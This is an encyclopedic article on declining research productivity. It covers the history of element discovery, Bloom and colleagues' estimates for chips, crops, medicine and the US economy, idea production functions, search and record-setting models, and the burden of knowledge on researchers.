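# Research productivity and diminishing returns as a field's easiest problems are used up

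## What it means for a field to run out of easy problems

Research has diminishing returns when the same amount of it yields less progress as a field matures. The usual explanation is that researchers solve the easiest problems first, leaving harder ones for later. Economists have looked for this effect in computer chips, crops, medicine and national productivity, and researchers who study science have looked in records of discovery. They disagree about how strong it is, because the researchers who solve the easy problems also build tools that make the hard ones easier.

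The chemical elements give a simple example. In October 1807 Humphry Davy, a chemist at the Royal Institution in London, isolated potassium, and a few days later sodium. *On Some New Phenomena of Chemical Changes Produced by Electricity* describes his method. He first ran a current through a solution of potash, a potassium compound, in water, but only the water split. Perfectly dry potash did not conduct. He then left a small piece in the air for a few seconds, where it absorbed just enough moisture to conduct, and the current melted and decomposed it. Globules of metal appeared on the negative side. His apparatus was a large battery, a platinum disc and a platinum wire.

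Two centuries later, it took six institutions and a two-year campaign to fill the next empty place in the periodic table, element 117. According to the US Department of Energy's *International Team Discovers Element 117* (2010), a reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee ran for 250 days to make 22 milligrams of berkelium, a radioactive metal, which then took 90 days to purify. An accelerator at Dubna in Russia fired calcium ions at the berkelium for 150 days and produced six atoms of the new element. Researchers had already made element 118, having skipped 117 because berkelium was so hard to get. "The experiments are getting harder," said Ken Moody, a member of the team, who had thought 20 years earlier that the field was finished.

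Attempts to make element 119 have not yet succeeded. The Dubna institute searched for it for four months in 2026 without a conclusive result and plans to try again from April to August 2027, according to Взгляд's *Российские ученые запланировали синтез 119-го элемента на 2027 год* (2026).

Isolating potassium had not always been an easy problem, though, because a problem's difficulty depends on the methods available. Antoine Lavoisier, the leading chemist of the generation before Davy, suspected that potash and soda were compounds but could not tell what was in them, according to a history of the elements from the University of Waterloo. The problem became easier with the battery, which Alessandro Volta had described about eight years before Davy's experiment. Davy credited "new methods of investigation", and in 1808 he used them to isolate four more metals, according to the magazine Distillations.

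### Difficulty, productivity and pace

*Research effort* is the amount of research input, measured in researchers, computing, or money adjusted for researchers' wages. *Research productivity* is research output divided by research effort. *Depletion* is the rise in the average difficulty of the remaining problems as researchers solve the easier ones. A *method gain* is a better tool, technique or concept that reduces the effort needed to solve a given problem, such as Volta's battery.

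Research spending has to be adjusted for wages to show how much research effort it buys. If a laboratory's budget doubles from $10 million to $20 million while a researcher's salary doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, the budget still buys 100 researchers' time, so research effort has not changed. The central study in this debate, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), measures effort this way. The method also partly accounts for talent, since a less able recruit usually earns less and so adds less to the total.

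Depletion, falling productivity and slowing progress are different, and each can occur without at least one of the others. The invented field below starts with 100 researchers and problems that each take ten researcher-years.

| Case | Effort per remaining problem with the original methods | Method gain | Effort actually needed | Researchers | Problems solved per year | Problems per researcher per year |
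|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 researcher-years | none | 10 researcher-years | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Methods outrun depletion | 30 researcher-years | 6-fold | 5 researcher-years | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Depletion outruns methods, field doubles | 40 researcher-years | 2-fold | 20 researcher-years | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Depletion outruns methods, field stays the same size | 40 researcher-years | 2-fold | 20 researcher-years | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |

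If methods improve faster than problems get harder, each researcher can solve twice as many problems as before even when the remaining ones are three times as hard. If each researcher instead solves half as many as at the start but the field has doubled in size, the total number of solutions stays the same. Progress slows only when productivity per researcher falls and the field doesn't hire enough researchers to make up for it.

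Computer chips have improved steadily while research productivity has fallen. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues take that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and find that the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as percentage growth in transistor density per unit of effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting value.

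Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, made a similar separation for whole fields. In his model, the pace of discovery is effort multiplied by ease, so if effort doubles while ease halves, the pace stays the same. He used size as a stand-in for ease, assuming that big asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones, and light elements easier than heavy ones. The average diameter of newly found asteroids shrank by about 2.5% a year from 1802 to 2008, halving every 28 years or so, and a smooth exponential curve fits the record closely. The curves for mammals and elements fit much less well. Chemists kept adding about four elements per decade over the long run, even as the new ones became heavier and less stable. But no element has been added in the past ten years, according to a BBC article reprinted in Oslobođenje as *Hoće li se periodni sistem elemenata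 ikada dovršiti* (2026).

Asteroid discoveries, by contrast, grew roughly exponentially because telescopes improved, even as the average new asteroid got smaller. In April 2026 the University of Washington (2026) announced that the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile had found more than 11,000 unknown asteroids in preliminary data. The observations took about six weeks, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *11,000 new asteroids discovered by a brand new observatory*. The pace of discovery clearly jumped, but research productivity may not have, since research effort includes the cost of building the telescope.

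Some fields end because nothing is left to find, however much effort researchers make. Arbesman's example is the search for the major organs of the human body, which began in antiquity and finished in 1880, when Ivar Sandström found the parathyroid gland in humans.

### The idea production function

Economists write the link between effort and progress as an *idea production function*, a formula that gives the rate of progress from research effort and from what people already know. In its simplest form it is:

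growth rate of A = α × S

A is the level of technology. In studies of a whole economy, it usually means total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. S (for "scientists") is research effort, and α (alpha) is research productivity, a constant that converts effort into growth. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, 2,000 produce 4%, and they can sustain that rate indefinitely because α never falls.

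The economist Paul Romer used this form in 1990, largely because it was convenient, and said that steady exponential growth was closer to an assumption than a result. In 1995 Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, pointed out that the number of US scientists and engineers in research and development had grown about fivefold between 1950 and 1987, with no comparable increase in the growth rate of income per person. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, recounts this in the essay *Draft for comment*.

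The general form allows for this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives it as:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how the growth rate changes when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only about 41%, and doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. Values below 1 describe a field in which people duplicate each other's work or crowd onto the same questions, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results and check them with λ = 3/4. With the lower value, the 18-fold rise in chip research counts as just under nine-fold, so the fall in productivity is still large. They add that economists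 have not agreed on the right value, and that one has considered a λ above 1 because researchers help each other.

The exponent β determines how fast research productivity falls as the level of technology, A, rises. If β is 0, productivity doesn't fall. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves productivity, and if β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. A negative β would mean that research becomes more productive as knowledge accumulates.

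A useful result follows with little algebra. For growth to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, and this happens when

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) ÷ β

With λ = 1 and β = 2, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year indefinitely. Progress can therefore stay exponential even when β is positive, as long as effort keeps growing. If effort stops growing, progress slows but does not stop. With β = 2, the growth rate falls to a quarter of its former level by the time A has doubled. Under this formula ideas never run out, so it cannot describe a field with a finite number of things to discover, such as the anatomy of major organs.

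β measures the net effect of a higher A, not depletion alone. When A is higher, the easy ideas have gone, but researchers also have better instruments and more knowledge to work with. β can also reflect other factors. *Draft for comment* points out that research productivity is a residual, calculated by dividing growth by effort, so slow adoption of inventions or badly run institutions would lower it just as harder problems would.

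β can also change over a field's life. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues measured output as years of life saved and, in one version, effort as the number of published clinical trials. Research productivity, the years of life saved per trial, rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder.

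### What counts as output

All of this depends on the unit of output. In the case of chips, doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while research effort grew 18-fold. Each unit of effort at the end of the period therefore added well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in 1971, but the percentage increase it produced was only an eighteenth as large. With any β between zero and one in the formula, percentage growth per researcher falls while the absolute gain per researcher grows. For chips, β is estimated at about 0.2.

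Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages because the theories they wanted to test predict constant percentage growth from a constant number of researchers. They concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice of percentages can look odd to an outsider. *Draft for comment* compares it to a company whose sales staff grows from five to ten, each still selling $1 million a year. The same percentage growth now takes twice as many people, but nobody would say that the staff's productivity had halved.

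Other units have problems too. Patents cover both small and large improvements, and the value of a patent may change over the decades. A count of solved problems gives the discoveries of potassium and element 117 the same weight, although Davy produced pieces of metal and the Dubna team produced six atoms. Papers are the easiest to count and perhaps the least informative. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) list at least five measures of research productivity that do not rise and fall together. They cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who took up AI writing tools posted between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on field and background. They find no matching gain in measures of novelty or in the number of breakthroughs.

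### Where the main views part

These measurements have led to three positions. The first is that ideas get harder to find because, in most fields, using up the easy problems slows research more than better methods speed it up, so steady progress takes ever more research effort. The main evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues, who report that percentage growth per unit of effort has fallen for chips, most crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

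Other researchers accept that the measured figure has fallen but attribute the fall to causes other than depletion. The explanations Castellacci and colleagues record include flawed measurement and a change in the kind of technology researchers produce, though critics have attacked these explanations too.

A third group holds that new tools and new fields renew the supply of tractable problems. With Volta's battery, a problem that Lavoisier had been unable to solve took only a few weeks, and this group thinks such cases are common enough to matter for science as a whole.

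Researchers disagree about what counts as output, since a fall in percentage growth need not matter to someone who cares about absolute steps. They also disagree about whether new fields make up for decline in old ones. Research on steam engines may have run into diminishing returns, but engineers moved on to electricity, then to the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. Bloom and colleagues reply that figures for the whole economy include every new field, and that productivity falls there too. But if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, the effort behind each product may hardly change, and productivity could be constant for each product while the economy-wide figures show an apparent decline. Bloom and colleagues therefore went on to study single crops and single diseases.

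The remaining disagreement is over whether methods improve fast enough to offset the loss of easy problems, and it is the hardest to settle from productivity figures. If research productivity halves, the problems may have become twice as hard, or four times as hard while the tools became twice as good.

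## The case that ideas are getting harder to find

Romer's model implies that more researchers mean faster growth, which economists call a scale effect. The argument that ideas are getting harder to find began when Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. He proposed a modified model in which growth still comes from research, but the long-run growth rate depends on factors such as population growth.

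Jones, Bloom and their co-authors later tested the assumption behind the failed prediction, that a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. In the idea production function, this means that β is zero. The value of β matters for policy because if it is zero, a government that permanently pays for more researchers gets permanently faster growth. If β is positive, the extra researchers speed up growth only temporarily, though the economy remains richer than it would have been.

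The test compares a technology's growth rate with the research effort behind it. If β is zero, the growth rate should rise in proportion to research effort. Bloom and colleagues think the result holds whichever output measure is used, because research effort has risen strongly while growth rates have shown no trend.

### The US economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure research output as the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade since the 1930s. They measure research effort as spending on what the national accounts call intellectual property products, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This spending is mostly on research and development but also covers software, music, books and films.

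Research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth was lower at the end than at the start. Research productivity, meaning growth in total factor productivity per unit of research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. The decline was interrupted only in the 1990s, when growth recovered enough to raise research productivity slightly above its 1980s level.

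Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) find in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the number of US researchers has followed nearly the same path as wage-adjusted research spending. The number of researchers across the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has risen 3.4-fold since 1981.

Bloom and colleagues use these figures to answer the objection that new technologies make up for decline in old ones. Even if all growth came from inventing new products, 23 times the research effort would have produced 23 times the growth rate if research productivity had been constant.

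This reply does not rule out that the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, as several economists proposed in the late 1990s. Suppose an economy goes from ten researchers working on one product to 100 researchers working on ten products. Each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before, so the economy's growth rate is unchanged. Dividing that rate by the total number of researchers would show a tenfold fall in productivity, even though research on each product was as productive as before.

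### Computer chips

Chips are the best-known of the single technologies in the study. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law means that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues measured this effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they estimated how much of the spending to include from the share of the company's patents that were in semiconductors.

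The size of the decline depends on which research spending is included. Research productivity fell eightfold by the narrowest industry-wide count and 26-fold by the broadest. Early spending matters most, because omitting companies that later faded, such as Fairchild, would understate it and exaggerate later growth. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's estimated research spending in 1971, and counting Intel alone would give a 347-fold fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues also measured progress by growth in the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity instead of transistor density. On that measure, research productivity fell between fivefold and 11-fold.

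### Crops

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as the growth in yield per acre on US farms. They measured research effort in two ways. The narrow measure covers public and private research on the plants themselves, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds research on protecting crops, for example with better herbicides and pesticides.

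| Crop | Rise in effort, narrow measure | Change in research productivity | Rise in effort, broad measure | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | down 52-fold | 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | down 19-fold | 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | up 1.3% a year |

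Among the crop series, research productivity rose only for cotton on the broad measure of research effort. The growth rate of cotton yields nearly tripled between 1969 and 2009, while effort on that measure rose only 1.7-fold. Research productivity fell for corn, where yield growth dropped by more than half despite the extra research.

Yields are an imperfect measure of technology, since weather, pests and farmers' choices also affect them. But an essay published by the OECD reports that broader measures of technological progress in US agriculture also show a slowdown, and that changes in climate or pests do not easily explain it.

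### Medicine

US life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line, not exponentially, so for medicine Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentage growth. This makes the test for constant research productivity easier to pass, because a fixed amount of effort has to save only the same number of years of life annually, not a growing number. They measure effort by the number of publications on a disease or, more narrowly, the number that report clinical trials.

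Research on heart disease became less productive even by this easier test. The number of trials rose 24-fold while the years of life saved per trial fell 25-fold, so the annual gain hardly changed. For breast cancer, trials rose 16-fold and the years of life saved per trial fell 23-fold.

The evidence is weaker for cancer as a whole. Annual gains roughly tripled between 1975 and 2006. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year when measured per trial, but by only 0.6% a year when measured per publication, a rate at which it would take more than a century to halve. Productivity initially rose, until the mid-1980s, and the figures for breast cancer alone also show an early rise.

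Bloom and colleagues also measure research productivity in drug development, using the number of new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year as output. These are drugs whose active substance is not a version of an existing one. From 1970 to 2015, research effort grew by 6% a year, while approvals per unit of effort fell by 3.5% a year. Productivity was lowest in 2007, at an eleventh of its 1970 level, and had recovered to about a fifth of the 1970 level by 2014. Bloom and colleagues rely more on their figures for single diseases, partly because a simple count gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one.

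### Listed companies

These case studies are biased toward technologies with good records of research spending, so they may not be representative. Bloom and colleagues also considered solar panels, genome sequencing, lighting, aircraft speed and the internal combustion engine, but dropped them because they could not measure the research effort.

To cover more of the economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines US listed companies that report research spending, measuring output as growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. Among the 469 companies with sales figures across three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, while research productivity, measured as sales growth per unit of effort, fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose in about 12% of these companies and was roughly constant, changing by less than 1% a year, in only 4%.

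Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is less precise, since a company's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas. They also exclude decades in which a company shrank, because negative research productivity makes no sense in their framework. When they include these companies and count any growth rate below 1% as 1%, the sample doubles to 986 and research productivity falls by a factor of 7.9.

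### A remaining loophole

The studies of single products and companies are evidence against the idea that research only looks less productive because it is spread over more products. Bloom and colleagues concede that their overall interpretation could still be wrong in one way. Research productivity might be constant for inventing entirely new products, if the number of people doing that work has not grown and all the additional researchers have gone into improving existing products.

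Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because a growing research workforce would have to keep moving into the work with falling returns and never into the work with constant returns. They know of no growth model with a growing population in which that would happen. They mention a related possibility, that "corn" and "computer chips" are each collections of many products, and that the research effort on each product has stayed constant. They also list explanations other than harder problems, such as tighter regulation and research meant to protect a company's market position.

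### What the estimates of β show

The table gives the main estimates. The half-life is the number of years research productivity takes to halve, which is also how often research effort has to double to keep the same pace. For chips, effort has to double about every ten years. Duplication of work among researchers doesn't affect this figure, because it reflects how much effort actually grew while the pace stayed the same.

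| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Half-life in years | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 | just over 3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, narrow measure | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, broad measure | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, broad measure | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Wheat, broad measure | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
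| Cotton, narrow measure | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, broad measure | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | none (rising) | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | not applicable |
| All cancers, per trial | 1975–2006 | −5.1% | 14 | not applicable |
| Heart disease, per trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | not applicable |
| Listed companies, sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

Medicine has no β because its output is a number of drugs or years of life, not a growth rate.

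Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have improved faster than almost anything else, and companies keep spending more on them. This is possible because diminishing returns can be weak even when research productivity falls quickly. Their strength, β, is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, β is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3.

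Each doubling of transistor density therefore lowers research productivity by only about 13%, whereas each doubling of total factor productivity lowers it by about 88%. If β for chips had been 3, research effort would have had to nearly triple every year to sustain Moore's law. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because the industry added researchers quickly and doubled transistor density more than 20 times. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies accepted the decline because better chips were worth the cost, given how many industries use computing.

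Where β is above 1, each unit of effort adds less in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms, so the complaint that percentage growth is the wrong yardstick is reasonable for chips but not for these cases. In a later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) notes that even gains of a fixed size are getting harder to achieve in the US economy. The same is true of corn. Yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so a 52-fold fall in percentage growth per unit of effort means that each unit now adds at most 1/25 as many bushels per acre as before.

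The listed companies, with β at 1.1, are closer to the dividing line. Each unit of their research effort adds nearly as much to sales in absolute terms as before. Their research productivity fell 11% a year, the steepest decline in the table, but this is weak evidence that the absolute gains from each unit of effort are shrinking.

The estimates depend somewhat on how wages are measured. As more people went to college, the average ability of graduates may have fallen. If so, the wage of a researcher of fixed ability rose faster than average graduate earnings. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. The estimated decline in research productivity for the US economy then shrinks from 5.1% to 4.1% a year and its β falls to 2.5, while β for chips stays at 0.2.

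### Growth that needs ever more researchers

If β is positive, growth stays steady only while research effort keeps growing. With λ set to 1, the steady growth rate is the growth rate of effort divided by β. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something outside it, usually population growth. With effort rising by 4.3% a year and β at about 3, the formula gives growth of about 1.4% a year, close to the US average of 1.5%. The match is only a consistency check, since the estimate of β comes from the same data.

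If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate after t years is the initial rate divided by (1 + β × initial rate × t). If growth starts at 1.5% and β is 3, it halves in about 22 years and is below 0.3% after a century. Technology would then be about 1.8 times its starting level, compared with about 4.5 times if growth had stayed at 1.5%.

Growth in the research workforce has already slowed. Bloom and colleagues show that US research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. In Japan the rate fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. They raise the possibility that this contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth in the years before 2017.

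In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. US income per person has grown 2% a year since the 1950s, and Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of that. Jones attributes 0.7 points to a rising share of people in research, including outside the US, 0.5 to more schooling, 0.3 to better use of people and capital, and 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work. People and capital were better used partly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

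Jones describes this as a rough calculation. The split between population growth and a rising research share depends on his assumption about how much additional researchers raise income. But most of the sources of growth he identifies cannot keep growing indefinitely. Average schooling rose from four years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and the share of young Americans who finish a four-year degree has stayed at about a third since the 1990s.

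How long the benefit of a one-off change lasts depends on β. Suppose a permanent rise in the share of people doing research lifts growth to 2% a year, and the long-run rate is 1%. In Jones's model, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. With a low enough β, the temporary boost could last longer than any government plans for, so the difference from Romer's model would hardly matter in practice.

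In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) expect US growth to slow at some point as the gains from schooling and a rising research share fade. They add that China, India and other emerging economies could keep the world's supply of researchers growing rapidly for another few decades, and that artificial intelligence could raise growth if machines replace some workers.

In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, compares innovation to mining, in which early workers take what is easiest to reach. He expects stagnation by default even if institutions work well, whereas many commentators blame slower progress on faults in scientific culture or institutions that reform could fix. He thinks better institutions would help less than population growth, advanced AI, or giving more people in poor countries the chance to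 become researchers.

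## Why the easy problems go first: search and the burden of knowledge

Economists have proposed two mechanisms to explain why research productivity falls. In the first, research is a search for better techniques, and the better the current technique is, the harder it is to beat. In the second, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute anything new.

### Counting records

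In a search model, each attempt at an invention is a random draw from a distribution of possible results, and it counts only if it beats every earlier draw. A wheat breeder might test hundreds of crosses, but a cross is worth planting only if it outperforms the best existing variety. Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev published a model of this kind in 1976. Samuel Kortum built a theory of growth on it in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

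Suppose researchers have made K independent draws from the same distribution and then make one more. Each of the K + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/(K + 1). Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to weather records in Palo Alto. If the climate does not change, the chance that today is the hottest day so far depends only on how many days people have measured.

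The first draw is always a record, the second is a record half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

expected records after K draws = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.577

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, treats ideas as random draws and assumes that an idea is patentable only if it beats all earlier ideas for the same product. Each tenfold increase in draws then adds about 2.3 patentable ideas on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Ten draws produce about 2.9, 100 produce 5.2 and 1,000 produce 7.5.

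A constant number of researchers therefore sets fewer records each year. They can expect about 0.1 records in the tenth year of a search and about 0.01 in the hundredth. Starting with twice as many researchers doesn't change these rates and adds only about 0.7 of a record in total. But if the cumulative number of draws grows by 5% a year, 1,000 separate products together yield about 50 records a year indefinitely.

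This matched Kortum's patent data. Domestic patent applications in the US had shown little trend since the 1920s, and the patents that France, Germany, the UK and the US granted to their own residents showed no trend between 1952 and 1990. In his model, companies keep hiring researchers because a better technique is worth more in a larger economy. He acknowledges that inventors may instead have started patenting a smaller share of their inventions, though surveys of research managers did not support this explanation.

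Longer data series fit Kortum's model less well. The model implies a constant flow of valuable ideas, but Charles Jones points out that the annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially over time. This counts against the model's account of growth, but not against the arithmetic of records, which holds for any independent draws from an unchanging distribution.

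### What a record is worth

Progress depends on the size of the records as well as their number. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K. The best result is therefore close to the level that only one draw in K exceeds. This level depends on how quickly very good results become rare in the upper tail of the distribution.

The table compares three distributions. In the power-law (Pareto) case, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−a), where a = 3. In the exponential case, that chance is e^(−x). In the bounded case, draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

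| Draws | Expected records | Typical best, power-law tail | Typical best, exponential tail | Typical best, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 10 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 22 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 100 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

With a power-law tail, every tenfold increase in draws multiplies the best result by the same factor, about 2.15. If the number of draws grows exponentially, so does the technology. With an exponential tail, every tenfold increase adds the same amount, 2.3, which is a shrinking percentage of the current best, so exponential growth in draws produces linear progress. In the bounded case, almost all the possible improvement comes within the first 100 draws, and later records improve on earlier ones very little.

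Kortum proves that the power law is the only distribution in which the average percentage gain from a new record does not depend on how good the technology already is. Charles Jones finds the power law an uncomfortably strong assumption. He shows that a thin-tailed distribution can also support steady percentage growth, but only if the number of draws grows far faster than exponentially, as it could if researchers test combinations of a growing stock of ideas.

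The power-law case leads straight to the idea production function. If A is the best technique so far and S is the number of draws per year, the number of draws it took to reach A is about A^a, and so

growth rate of A = (1/a) × S × A^(−a)

This is the general formula with λ equal to 1 and β equal to a. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of just over 3 for the US economy, which would mean that a tenfold increase in cumulative research roughly doubles productivity. Kortum cites statistical studies in which the same increase raises productivity by at most about 26%, corresponding to a β above 10. With values like these, he finds that industrial research explains only 10–20% of productivity growth. Bloom and colleagues get a lower β because they attribute all productivity growth to research.

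For chips, a β of 0.2 would require a tail so heavy that the average draw is infinitely good, a case Kortum excludes. More likely, each generation of chips and equipment gave designers better options to choose from, so they were not drawing from a fixed distribution.

### A field of 1,000 problems

Search models describe repeated attempts to improve one thing. Many fields look more like a list of separate problems, some far harder than others. Imagine a field with 1,000 problems that take anywhere from one researcher-day to ten billion. They are spread evenly over these ten orders of magnitude, so a hundred problems take between one and ten days each, another hundred take between ten and 100, and so on. Researchers solve the easiest problems first.

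| Problems solved | Average effort for the latest 100 (researcher-days per problem) | Total effort so far (researcher-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 390 |
| 200 | 39 | 4,300 |
| 300 | 390 | 43,000 |
| 400 | 3,900 | 430,000 |
| 500 | 39,000 | 4.3 million |

With each tenfold rise in total effort, the field solves about 100 more problems. Economists call this logarithmic returns, because the number of solutions grows with the logarithm of effort. If the field has about 16 researchers, who together work 3,900 days a year, the third hundred problems take ten years, the fourth hundred take 100 years and the fifth hundred take 1,000 years.

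Now suppose the researchers, after solving 300 problems, discover a method that makes every remaining problem ten times easier. The fourth hundred then takes ten years instead of 100, but the fifth takes 100 years, so the old pace lasts for only one more hundred problems. To keep solving 100 problems every ten years with the same staff, the field would need another tenfold improvement in methods each decade, or about 26% a year.

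More researchers can substitute for better methods. If research effort grows by 4.3% a year, as it has in the US since the 1930s, it takes about 54 years to rise tenfold, which is enough to solve another 100 problems. If methods also improve by 4.3% a year, solving those problems takes about 27 years.

This result depends on problems being spread evenly across orders of magnitude of difficulty. If each order of magnitude contained ten times as many problems as the one below it, a tenfold rise in effort would multiply the number of solved problems by about three. Returns would still diminish, but much less sharply, and a large improvement in methods would bring many solutions at once.

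### Ideas as a mine

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that the number of first-rate findings in science as a whole grows with the logarithm of the total effort, so a steady flow of them requires exponentially growing resources. Scientists begin with the conditions they can most easily create, then need ever more powerful equipment to reach new temperatures, pressures and energies, as in the change from Davy's battery to the accelerator at Dubna. Rescher held that there will always be more to discover, but that science slows down once society can no longer keep increasing its spending.

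Karnofsky calls his version "innovation as mining". He starts by noting that the most admired scientists and artists come disproportionately from the distant past, even though far more people now have the education to compete with them. In physics, he points out, Newton's laws are reasonably accurate in most situations, and the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, is extremely accurate in nearly all. Further theories can improve accuracy only slightly and in increasingly exotic cases, though he adds that some of these cases may matter a great deal in practice, as they did for the transistor.

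The idea is harder to apply to art, because a symphony does not use up a fact about nature. Karnofsky, in *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, suggests that audiences enjoy a work less when it resembles one they already know, so each admired work rules out others like it. As evidence, he notes that film sequels are usually worse than the originals, even though they can copy whatever worked and often have larger budgets. New versions of software, which only has to be useful, are almost always better.

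He doesn't think this applies to all art. Older works also give artists material to quote and subvert, which may fully compensate when the audience consists of devoted fans. He calls the argument speculative and proposes experiments, such as telling people that one of two paintings influenced the other and testing whether their ratings change when the claimed order is reversed. Even if he is right about art, the mechanism is a demand for originality. An engineer can reuse an old idea without making the product worse, so the argument adds little support to the claim about science.

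### The burden of knowledge

Research could also become less productive even if the problems got no harder. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that researchers must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates. They can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for discovery, or by learning a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues for knowledge outside it.

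He looked for both responses in US patents. The 2.1 million patents granted between 1975 and 1999 list their inventors, and he found birth dates for about 56,000 of these people through a website that compiles public records. All three of his measures moved in the direction he expected:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories.
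- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35.
- The probability that a lone inventor switched fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade. He used lone inventors because a member of a team can enter a new field by relying on a colleague's expertise.

The age data are the weakest of the three. They cover only 7.5% of US inventors, mostly people who had not yet assigned their patent rights to a company, and the trend is estimated from about 6,500 of them. Jones finds that the result holds after adjusting for the differences he can observe. Nobel Prize winners show a similar trend. Over the twentieth century, the age at which they did their prize-winning work rose by about six years, and the age at which they finished their highest degree rose by about four.

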